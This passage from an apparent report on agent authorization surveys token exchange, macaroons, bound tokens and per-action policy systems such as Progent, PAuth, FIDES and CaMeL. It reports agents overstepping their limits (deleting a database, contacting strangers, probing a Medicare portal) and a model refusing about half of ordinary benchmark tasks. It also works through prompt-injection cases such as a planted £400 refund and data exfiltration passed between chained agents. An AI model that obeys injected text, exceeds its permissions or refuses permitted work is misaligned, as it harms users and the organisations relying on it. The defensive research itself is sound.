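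The press accounts attribute the entry to software flaws and do not mention a stolen credential, so it is unclear what identity the agents had in Anthropic's systems. A list of the outside products connected to the company's sales, personnel and IT systems, with the data each could read, would have shown the exposure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called such connections a huge problem for everyone.

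### Which remedies would have worked

Six published cases are not enough to tell how common each kind of misuse is, because a company whose agent deletes an internal file has little reason to announce it. Lemkin posted about the deletion himself, AISI disclosed its own runs, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by searching old records.

Larger collections have the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, takes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the company's reports about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR warns that companies may have failed to report, or even to notice, much more severe incidents.

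For the six cases themselves, the likely effect of each remedy is as follows:

| Case | Misuse of access | Better authentication | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Hijacked | No effect | Less data at risk, but the attack still works |
| Replit | Mistaken | No effect | Prevents the deletion |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen | Probably prevents the theft of data | Less data lost |
| Medicare portal | Mistaken | No effect | Prevents it only if the agent cannot reach the portal |
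| AISI's test runs | Mistaken | Little effect | Prevents most of the actions |
| Cathedral | Entry through connected software | Depends on the flaws | Less data exposed |

The Drift theft is the best argument for stronger authentication. Lodderstedt and colleagues had recommended bound tokens seven months earlier, and these would have been useless to the thieves unless they had also copied the keys the tokens were bound to. But a customer cannot adopt bound tokens alone, because Salesforce has to support them and Salesloft has to use them. The customer may have more control over permissions. For example, a chatbot that only passes on sales enquiries does not need to read support cases.

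Replit's agent could have done its development work on a separate database, so narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion with little disruption to that work. The same remedy is harder to apply to AISI's agents. A list of approved websites would have blocked much of their contact with strangers. But developers publish many tools on GitHub, where one of them proposed its malicious code. If the list had included GitHub, AISI would also have needed a rule that allowed downloads but blocked new accounts, messages and code changes.

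Cathedral's agents exploited software flaws. If one of those flaws let them bypass a login, a stronger login would not have kept them out. Either way, limiting what each connected product could read would have reduced the exposure.

Neither remedy fits EchoLeak or the Medicare intrusion well. Copilot has to read an employee's mail and files to be useful, and verifying an email's sender does not help when a genuine correspondent can write a malicious email. OpenAI's agent had to visit public websites that its operators could not list in advance, and a portal for health statistics was a reasonable place for it to look. An administrator reviewing either agent's permissions could have approved all of them. The harm came from specific requests that those permissions allowed, and from flaws in the systems that received them.

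## 2025 and 2026: credentials that narrow at each delegation

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in most of these cases, but there is a limit to how far an administrator can narrow them in advance. The alternative is to issue a credential for one task and reduce what it permits each time an agent delegates part of that task. The issuer must first decide whose name to put on the credential.

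### The user's name, the agent's name, or both

Suppose Ben, a trainee, joins Alice's department. He may read mail and records for all 200 accounts, which gives him 400 pairs of an action and an account, but he may not send mail, change records or issue refunds. Ben asks the records agent to help with a customer. That agent's own work is to read and change records, which also covers 400 pairs. What it can do for Ben depends on how it identifies itself to the department's tools:

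| Identity the agent presents | Pairs it can use for Ben | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 400 (read mail, read records) | Ben |
| Its own | 400 (read records, change records) | Records agent |
| Both | 200 (read records) | Ben and the records agent |

Letting the agent log in as Ben takes the least work, because his permissions are already set up in the tools. But the agent can then read customers' mail, which its job does not require. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard published in January 2020, calls this impersonation. The log shows only Ben's name for the agent's actions, a result South describes as "a black hole for accountability and forensics". If the agent opens a record without good reason, Ben cannot prove that he did not open it himself.

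If the agent has its own account, the log records what it did, and an administrator can disable it without locking Ben out. The agent can also work overnight, when no user is logged in. But it has the same permissions whoever is asking, so Ben can get it to change a record that he isn't allowed to change himself. The agent is then a confused deputy, although nobody has attacked it, and the log does not record that Ben asked for the change.

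With both names in the token, the records tool can allow only actions that Ben and the agent are both permitted to take, and can log both names. South recommends this instead of impersonation. It works only if the tool checks both names, since a tool that reads only Ben's will treat the agent as Ben. It also assumes the agent works for one person at a time. An agent in a team's chat channel may serve several people with different permissions, and South found no widely used protocol for that case.

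### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth Token Exchange is the standard way to obtain a token with both names. When the coordinator agent hands a refund to the refund agent, the exchange can run as follows:

1. The coordinator agent's program sends the authorization server the token that Alice granted it and a second token that identifies the refund agent. It also states which tool and which permissions the refund agent needs.
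2. The server checks both tokens and consults its own policy on who may act for whom.
3. The server issues a new token with Alice as the user and the refund agent as the current actor. The coordinator agent appears in a nested entry, as an earlier actor.
4. The refund agent presents the new token to the refund tool.

If the program leaves out the token that identifies the refund agent, the new token contains only Alice's name, and the refund agent impersonates her.

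The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but does not require it to, and leaves token format and policy to each deployment. A careless request can also produce a token that allows more than the sub-agent needs. Suppose a sub-agent has to read mail and write refunds, and the coordinator agent requests "read" and "write" at both the mail tool and the refund tool. Jones and colleagues treat this as a request for all four combinations, including permission to write mail. Separate requests for each tool would avoid this.

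The nested entries give an auditor the history of a request, but the standard bars a tool from using them to decide whether to allow it. The tool may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, so the refund tool cannot refuse a refund request for having passed through the mail agent.

The delegation history may also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note sent to the standard's working group in February 2026, describes how a compromised agent could combine tokens from two different jobs and receive a validly signed record of a delegation that never took place. A token can list who may act for its user, which makes this attack harder unless the compromised agent is on the list.

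### How a macaroon narrows

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every handover. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The credential relies on a keyed hash, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody without it can produce the code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

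Suppose that all requests to the department's three tools pass through one enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each request. It holds a secret key *K*. To make a macaroon, it picks a random identifier *n* and computes a code from the two, where *H* is the keyed hash:

*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *n*)

The macaroon consists of *n* and *s*₀, and it permits all 1,000 pairs. The enforcement point gives it to the department's ticket system, which is ordinary software. When a ticket arrives from the holder of account 17, the ticket system adds a restriction (Birgisson and colleagues' term is "caveat") and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

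*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "account = 17")

The coordinator agent receives *n*, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. It can now use five pairs, one for each action on account 17. To pass work to the mail agent, it repeats the step:

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "action = read mail or send mail")

It makes similar macaroons for the other two sub-agents, starting from *s*₁ each time:

| Holder | Restrictions | Pairs |
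|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | None | 1,000 |
| Coordinator agent | Account 17 | 5 |
| Mail agent | Account 17, read or send mail | 2 |
| Records agent | Account 17, read record | 1 |
| Refund agent | Account 17, issue refund | 1 |

No sub-agent may change the customer's record, because this ticket does not call for it.

When the mail agent sends a message, it presents *n*, its two restrictions and *s*₂. The enforcement point starts from *K*, recomputes the chain of codes and compares the last one with *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. It needs no existing record of the mail agent or of the coordinator agent making this macaroon.

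The mail agent cannot remove either restriction. A macaroon without the limit on actions would need the code *s*₁, which the agent cannot compute from *s*₂. A macaroon without the limit on accounts would need a code computed with *s*₀, which the agent has never had. The agent can add the restriction "account = 18", but the enforcement point requires all restrictions to hold. No request concerns both account 17 and account 18, so the resulting macaroon would permit no requests.

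The hashes prevent an agent that receives a narrowed macaroon from removing its restrictions, but they don't ensure that the sender chose the right ones. If the coordinator agent held the unrestricted macaroon, a customer's text could lead its model to make one for account 18, and the enforcement point would accept it. The ticket system therefore adds the account number before any model reads the message. Even if all four agents obeyed one another, a hijacked mail agent would then have a reach of only five pairs on this ticket, compared with 1,000 when the coordinator agent obeyed it and could use every account. But an agent that works on twelve tickets at once holds twelve macaroons, and its program has to prevent the model from picking the wrong one.

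A restriction can also require proof from another service, for example that a manager has approved a refund. The ticket system adds a restriction containing a new key, encrypted once for the approval service and once for the enforcement point. If the manager approves, the approval service uses the key to make a second, short-lived macaroon, and the refund agent presents both macaroons. The enforcement point recovers the same key and uses it to check the second macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues also require the agent to bind the second macaroon to the original before sending it, so that a fraudulent service that receives it cannot reuse it elsewhere.

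Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, a limitation that the designers of macaroons acknowledged. Checking requires *K*, and anyone with *K* can make a macaroon without restrictions. If a payments company ran the refund tool, the department would have to share *K* with it or ask it to issue macaroons of its own. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) gives this as a reason why macaroons, as they stand, do not suit chains of agents. A later design called Biscuit also lets holders narrow a token, but Asor objects that its format does not come from the internet's main standards body.

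The lack of a standard may be the larger practical obstacle. Madden's (2024) slides on macaroons list it first among the reasons not to use them. The slides also show how to combine macaroons with OAuth by using a token's ordinary fields, such as scope, audience and expiry time, as restrictions.

### How binding defeats theft

A macaroon is a bearer credential, so a thief who copies the refund agent's macaroon can still issue refunds on account 17, although the loss is smaller than with a stolen token for 200 accounts.

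A bound token prevents this because the thief cannot sign a new proof without the refund agent's private key. DPoP also limits what the thief can do with an old proof found in the same log as the token. Each proof covers only one HTTP method at one address, and the tool can require a fresh number in each proof so that nobody can send it twice.

Binding a token to a key also prevents the common practice of passing one token to every agent. If the coordinator agent's token works only with the coordinator's key, the mail agent can't use a copy and has to obtain its own token. The authorization server can then give that token narrower permissions and record the delegation.

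Binding only the last and narrowest token in a chain is not enough, because narrowing a token offline leaves the wider one valid. If the coordinator agent's token is a bearer token, a thief who copies it gains all five pairs on account 17, even if the department has bound the sub-agents' tokens.

### The broker of Dantuluri and Sundi

Dantuluri and Sundi, who had found no built-in limits of this kind in three agent frameworks, combined narrowing, binding and outside checks in a program they call a broker. They hold it to a demanding standard, under which an agent must not exceed the authority it received even if an attacker writes everything its model produces. From this standard they derive eight requirements, the same protections that they looked for in the frameworks:

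| Requirement | In the refund deployment |
|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | An auditor can trace the refund agent's token back to Alice's grant |
| Narrowing | The coordinator agent cannot give a sub-agent more authority than it has |
| Bound tokens | A copy of the refund agent's token does not work for another program |
| Short lifetimes | The token expires soon after the ticket should be finished |
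| Automatic replacement of keys | A stolen private key soon stops working |
| Revocation that spreads | Cancelling the coordinator agent's token also cancels its sub-agents' tokens |
| A complete log that reveals tampering | Each refund appears with the chain of delegations behind it |
| Decisions outside the model | Ordinary code allows or refuses the refund |

The other seven depend on the last, because a hijacked model that controls access can simply grant it.

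The broker is about 160 lines of Python. When the coordinator agent hands work to the mail agent, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the mail agent's SPIFFE-style identity. The tokens use macaroon-style keyed hashes, but agents cannot narrow them without the broker. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks that the token's signature is valid, that the token has not been revoked, that it belongs to the calling agent, and that its restrictions allow the call.

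In the 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a shared token, but a mean of only 1.5 with the broker. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood eleven attacks on its design, including removing a restriction, using another agent's token and using a token derived from a revoked one. A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a token took about 5.4.

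These figures show that the broker enforces the limits it is given. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would work in a real company. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the experimenters assigned in an artificial environment. A records agent looking for duplicate payments would still need to read all 200 records. Dantuluri and Sundi emphasise the ratio less than the fact that a sub-agent's reach stays the same as the organisation adds tools. That follows from the design, as long as the sub-agent's tasks do not grow as well.

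The forgery test is weaker than it sounds, because any program that checks signatures correctly should pass it. Even with a code of only 128 bits, 200,000 random guesses would have less than one chance in 10³³ of success. The test is mainly useful for finding bugs in how the broker handles damaged tokens. The measured time is too short to include a trip across a network, which a broker on another machine would add, but that delay would still be small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

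The evaluation used no live model, so it does not show whether agents can finish ordinary work with such small grants, or how often they would have to stop and request more. The broker also relies on agents' identities being secure. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity successfully used the victim's stolen token, as the researchers expected.

Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy among the threats the broker blocks, but the broker can prevent such misuse only when the request falls outside the narrowed grant. If the kettle customer falsely claims to have returned the kettle, the refund agent's token for account 17 still permits the refund.

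The researchers have a commercial interest in this result, as they did in their audit. They have not released the broker's code, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests, but the methods are all published, and a competent programmer could build a similar broker and test it.

### Revoking authority down a chain

Suppose the coordinator agent exchanges Alice's token at 11:50 for a refund token that lasts an hour, and Alice withdraws her permission at noon. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, an exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. The refund agent can therefore keep issuing refunds until 12:50, unless the authorization server has added a link itself. A shorter lifetime reduces the problem with few drawbacks, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts a minute.

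The broker avoids the delay because it checks for revocation on every call. Once someone revokes the coordinator agent's token, the tokens derived from it fail too. However, no agent can work while the broker is down.

Macaroons also allow quick revocation if one enforcement point checks them all. Every macaroon derived from another begins with the same identifier *n*, so the enforcement point can revoke them all by refusing *n*. In the example above, this would stop work on every ticket. A department that wants to cancel one ticket at a time needs a separate starting macaroon for each. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest a restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. If each proof lasts a minute, authority ends within a minute of Alice's decision to revoke it.

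Revocation is hardest when many separate services check tokens offline. An agent may have passed narrower tokens to others without reporting it, and each service has to be notified that the chain is no longer valid. South calls this problem "largely unsolved". The Shared Signals Framework, a protocol from the OpenID Foundation, which also published South's paper, lets services notify one another of such events almost immediately, but it helps only if the services at the end of the chain take part.

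South also proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If the refund token works only once, a late revocation can cost the department at most one refund. An expiry time doesn't limit the number of refunds, and an agent can issue many in a minute. But enforcing a use limit requires counting uses, and services that check tokens separately would need to share the count.

Cancelling an agent's tokens leaves the agent registered, so it may be able to request new ones. When a department retires the refund agent or suspects that an attacker has taken it over, an administrator also has to delete its identity and remove it from every tool's access list. South warns that an identity left behind remains a dormant threat.

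### Existing standards or new foundations

These methods mostly extend systems that organisations already run. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) made an early case for that approach and proposed adding a signed delegation credential to OAuth and OpenID Connect. A service could use the credential to verify that it was dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represented, and what that person had allowed it to do.

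The credential could also state what the agent is unable to do. In the paper's example, a doctor's diagnostic agent reads only text but logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. It produces a diagnosis without watching a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning about missing information. If the credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

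South and colleagues propose letting users describe permissions in ordinary language, to be translated into precise rules. Alice might then not have to write "account = 17" herself. A model doing the translation could make mistakes, but it would work from Alice's words before any stranger's text entered the task. Someone could also read the rules before they took effect.

Nine months later, South concluded in the OpenID Foundation's paper that OAuth works well when an agent uses several tools within one trust domain while its user is present. It falls short when agents run unattended for long periods, act for several people at once, work across organisations or pass tasks to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues similarly found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks adequate rules for a chain of delegations.

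Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, go further and call existing systems "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of agents. (This is a different team from the one that studied callers' identities in MCP servers' code.) In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a financial planning agent creates a market analysis agent and a tax agent. They ask how much of the user's authority each new agent should inherit, and who is responsible if the tax agent reads another client's data. In another example, an online shop runs thousands of assistants that each last a few minutes, and the volume of tokens overwhelms its login system.

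One proposal would give each agent a decentralised identifier, a name whose owner can prove control of it with a private key, without depending on a single central provider. Verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by other parties, would describe the agent's origin, abilities and permissions. A directory would help agents find one another, and a shared layer would enforce policies and end an agent's sessions everywhere at once.

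Some of Huang and colleagues' objections apply more to how organisations use OAuth than to what it allows. They criticise permissions as broad as "read all data", but each service defines its own permissions and can make them narrower. They also describe token exchange as suited mainly to a single delegation. This is partly right, because the standard records longer chains but does not enforce narrower permissions at each step. They accept that OAuth suits a single agent acting with a user's explicit consent.

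Their strongest case concerns agents from two companies that share no login system. An agent from one company can prove that it controls a decentralised identifier, but the other company still has to decide whose statements about the agent to believe, as it does with signed agent cards. The shared layer for ending sessions would also need cooperation from every service the agent uses, as the Shared Signals Framework does.

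In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which the user registers each agent on a blockchain and activates it with a biometric check. The agent then produces a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program. The proof would expose an attacker who had secretly replaced the program, but not a customer's instruction in an email, because the registered program itself would be following it.

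*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) keeps delegation out of the token altogether, because a token's contents cannot change once the server has issued it. Instead, the organisation's authorization system stores delegations as relationships, such as "Alice lets the coordinator agent act for her on account 17", and checks them at each request. The organisation can add these relationships without rewriting its existing access rules. An employee might, for instance, let an agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network. The paper's evidence consists of formal proofs and speed tests on artificial data.

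Alice's department has little reason to adopt new foundations, because its agents and tools all belong to one organisation and its existing login system can already give each agent an identity and narrow its tokens. If the department hires the payments company to run the refund agent, existing standards leave more for the two organisations to work out themselves.

### The drafts of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth's standards, has begun to address the gaps. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, reports that in June the IETF's OAuth working group formally took up the subject of agents acting for users, and that several dozen individual drafts now cover parts of it. Publishing a draft does not mean that the IETF endorses it, and each version expires after at most six months.

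Several drafts propose fixes to the record of who acted for whom. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record the chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts a verifiable history of the delegations inside the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way for different kinds of token to describe the acting agent.

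Other drafts differ on whether an agent should be able to narrow a token by itself. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. The token's holder can narrow it offline. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) takes a similar approach. Any enforcement point could check, without contacting a server, that each token in a chain permits no more than the one before it, which removes the main limitation of macaroons.

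Sweeney instead involves a server in every delegation, so revocation takes effect at once throughout the chain. The server also keeps the user's real credentials and makes the calls itself, so agents see only the responses. A hijacked agent would have no password or OAuth token to leak. But the server would hold many users' credentials in one place, as Drift did, and an attacker who broke in could steal them all.

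Few of these proposals had advanced far by the summer. Sweeney reports that the IETF had approved one related document for publication, on carrying a user's identity from one trust domain to another. The document preserves the identity but does not limit what each agent along the way may do. Another working group was considering whether to adopt *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a general framework that covers both agents acting with a user's authority and agents acting with their own. It leaves the details of delegation to other documents.

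The draft versions by Liu and colleagues and by McGuinness expired in September and November. A department that wants tokens to narrow at each delegation can already use token exchange, but it has to write the narrowing rules into its own authorization server. A department that adopts one of the draft formats instead may have to replace it if the IETF settles on another.

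## 2025 and 2026: checking each action when it is taken

A narrow token can still permit the wrong payment. Suppose the refund agent holds a bound, short-lived token that allows only refunds on account 17. The customer's kettle cost £40, but the message contains an instruction to refund £400, or to pay a different bank account. If the model follows that instruction, the refund tool receives a valid token for the right action on the right account, and pays. The ticket system could have written "amount = £40" into the token, but only if it had the amount before any agent started work. Often an agent has to read the message and find the order to determine the amount.

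The amount and payee of a payment are certain only when the agent makes the call, so a check on them has to happen then. The check can compare them with a written policy, trace where they came from, or refer the call to a person or another model.

### Rules about a call's arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that meet them. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. For the kettle, a rule could allow "issue_refund" when the account is 17, the amount is at most £40 and the payee is the card used for the order. A request for £400 would fail, and the agent would receive an error message giving the reason, so it could continue with the rest of the ticket.

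Nobody can write such rules by hand for every ticket, so Progent has a language model write them. The model drafts a policy from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because the model may have read an attacker's text by then, Progent passes each proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. The change takes effect automatically if the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. Otherwise, it needs approval.

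In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which would need a fourth. The solver can prove that both changes widen the policy, but it cannot determine which one the user would want.

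Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents reportedly completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks without Progent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

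Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the policy. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. In the refund deployment, a customer who never returned the kettle could still get a £40 refund.

### Permissions derived from the task

An upper limit also permits every smaller amount. As Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth*, a $500 limit does not mean that an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. Their system, PAuth, lets each service work out the exact call it should expect from the user's own words. In their main example, a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account asks an agent to pay off a quarter of the card's balance from the bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. The process has five steps:

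1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. It sees the request and the list of available tools but no emails or web pages, so a stranger has no way to inject instructions.
3. Ordinary code extracts the one call that Chase should expect: a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
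4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed statement that also records which request produced the figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the statement. Chase verifies the signature, repeats the calculation and pays. If the agent asks for $301 or names another payee, Chase asks the user.

Nobody had to know the figure of $300 in advance, which a restriction written into a macaroon would have required.

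Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, adapted mainly from AgentDojo, and on 634 wrong calls that they wrote themselves. They used GPT-4.1 for most translations. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls by having the service ask the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file. One, for example, asked to update next month's rent but did not give the new amount. Once the researchers made the wording precise, all 100 tasks ran without a question.

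Alice's request to settle the refund tickets is of this vaguer kind. She could instead write "for each order that the warehouse has marked as returned, refund the purchase price to the card used for the order", and the refund tool could then check every refund. But this would be the conventional refund script of 2015 written in English, and she would lose much of the flexibility the department wanted from an agent.

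PAuth also lets the agent fill in missing details and show the user the revised text to sign. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it is circular for a model to help write the policy that governs it, because an attacker who manipulates the model can obtain wider permissions. PAuth avoids this problem during translation because the service's model does the translating. The risk returns when a hijacked agent proposes the revised text, and the only protection then is for the user to read it carefully. Every service that adopts PAuth also needs a language model and sees the whole request. Each translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038.

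### Tracking where data came from

The line asking for £400 does no harm if the system treats it only as something the customer wrote. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual labels. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either input is, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. An enforcement point can then refuse any refund whose payee came from an untrusted source.

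Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, first tried this on an ordinary agent. Once its model has read an untrusted email, everything the model writes counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded without the checks and none with them. But with the checks, the agent also completed far fewer tasks when there was no attack. The share completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack, and from about 82% to about 41% across all four settings, weighted by the number of tasks.

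Their own system, FIDES, loses less because it keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. When a tool returns the customer's message, FIDES stores it under a name such as "message_1" and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass that name to another tool, or get an answer to a question about the message from a separate model that has no tools. Willison had proposed this division between two models in April 2023.

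With the checks on, FIDES stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded even though the data was hidden, because the planning model could still open the stored text. Costa and colleagues put the loss from hiding alone at 6.3% of tasks, but the loss appears to be about 21 percentage points in their GPT-4o results for the four settings.

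FIDES can also restrict the separate model to answering yes or no, and a policy may let that answer influence the agent's next action. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, but it can still trigger a payment. If the model answers "has the customer returned the kettle?" from the customer's message, a false "yes" costs the department £40. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about asking whether a draft is approved for release. The yes-or-no format limits what a source can write, but doesn't give the source authority to approve anything. The refund agent should take its answer from the warehouse's records.

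CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by setting the plan before any outside data arrives. A planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, records each value's sources and permitted readers, then applies policies to those records at every tool call. In the kettle example, the program might read the message, have the separate model extract an order number, look up the price and issue one refund. The customer's text cannot add a second refund, but it can still lead the separate model to return the order number of a £400 television, and a policy on the data has to block that refund.

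*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. That result is for one agent working alone.

### When agents pass data to one another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that several agents can each run CaMeL and still be open to attack as a group. They asked a coordinator agent running on GPT-5.2 to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator agent both handled that text as data. The coordinator agent then inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction and emailed the details to the outside address.

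Under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, they prove that every hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and values that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output.

In October 2026 they reported results on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among two to four sub-agents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration:

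| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
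| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Separate CaMeL agents had already reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test, which partly explains its low completion figures. On the other 45 tasks, completion fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

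GPT-5.5 completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although none of the test's attacks had succeeded without it. That result alone would not justify using the defence, but the benchmark's attacks are fixed texts, and real attackers can revise theirs. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, attack emails also rarely worked until a model had revised them. Rewording an email does not help an attacker in the same way against multi-CaMeL, because the planning model never reads the email.

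Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. If a record is missing, a CaMeL agent can try an alternative step only if its program already contains one. The size of the loss also depends on the type of work. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell only from 87.5% to 79.5%.

The experiments ran without CaMeL's policies on data, so they test whether an attacker can add a step but not whether the system would catch an attacker changing £40 to £400. The interpreter also has a known gap. A value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted data decides whether the program changes it.

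### Approval by a person or a second model

A person can judge a tool call that no rule covers, but agents make many calls. Sharma and colleagues found that 44 of their 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. They argue that users cannot check this many requests and therefore turn on automatic approval.

Progent requests human approval less often, because only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo widened what the agent could do. When a person reviewed the first policy and each of those changes, attack success fell to 0%. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject an attacker's address. The 0% therefore shows what careful review can catch, but not how often a busy support manager would approve requests without reading them or how attention would change after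 fifty requests.

The headline figure of 1.0% came from the opposite setting, which approved every change. The model that writes the policy is then in effect the approver, so the figure roughly measures how often an automatic approver lets an attack through. The rate stayed below 5% with every other model tested in that role. Direct attacks on the policy model, such as planted text telling it to allow all tools whenever it updated a policy, raised attack success only slightly.

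Three detectors that scan text for injections did much worse on the same benchmark, with many false alarms and misses. This is probably because the policy model identifies which calls the task needs, which is easier than determining whether a piece of text is malicious. Progent also limits the policy model's input. The model first decides, without the result of a tool call, whether that call could justify changing the policy. It receives the result only if the answer is yes.

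Relevance to the task is still a weak test of permission. Zhou and Zhang make this distinction about Task Shield, which checks whether each action contributes to what the user asked for. A £400 refund could pass that check because it would help to settle the ticket, even if the agent wasn't authorised to issue it.

Refusing every expansion was the most secure of the automatic settings, but it meant the agent with the emailed to-do list could do nothing after finding the list.

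### Why one check is not enough

An agent can change its plan while keeping the same goal. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on its own machine or send them to an outside analysis service. Both plans produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Permission to read the records does not cover disclosing them, so a change of plan calls for a new decision about permission.

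Approval can also lapse while an action waits. Suppose Alice approves the £40 refund at noon and the refund tool queues it for the evening. At three o'clock, warehouse staff open the returned box and find it empty, so Alice withdraws her approval. If the tool checked for approval only when the request entered the queue, it will still pay the refund, so it has to check again immediately before paying.

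Actions can each pass a separate check but together exceed what the user allowed. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each with a limit of one, and they buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. The check and the reservation must happen in a single step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

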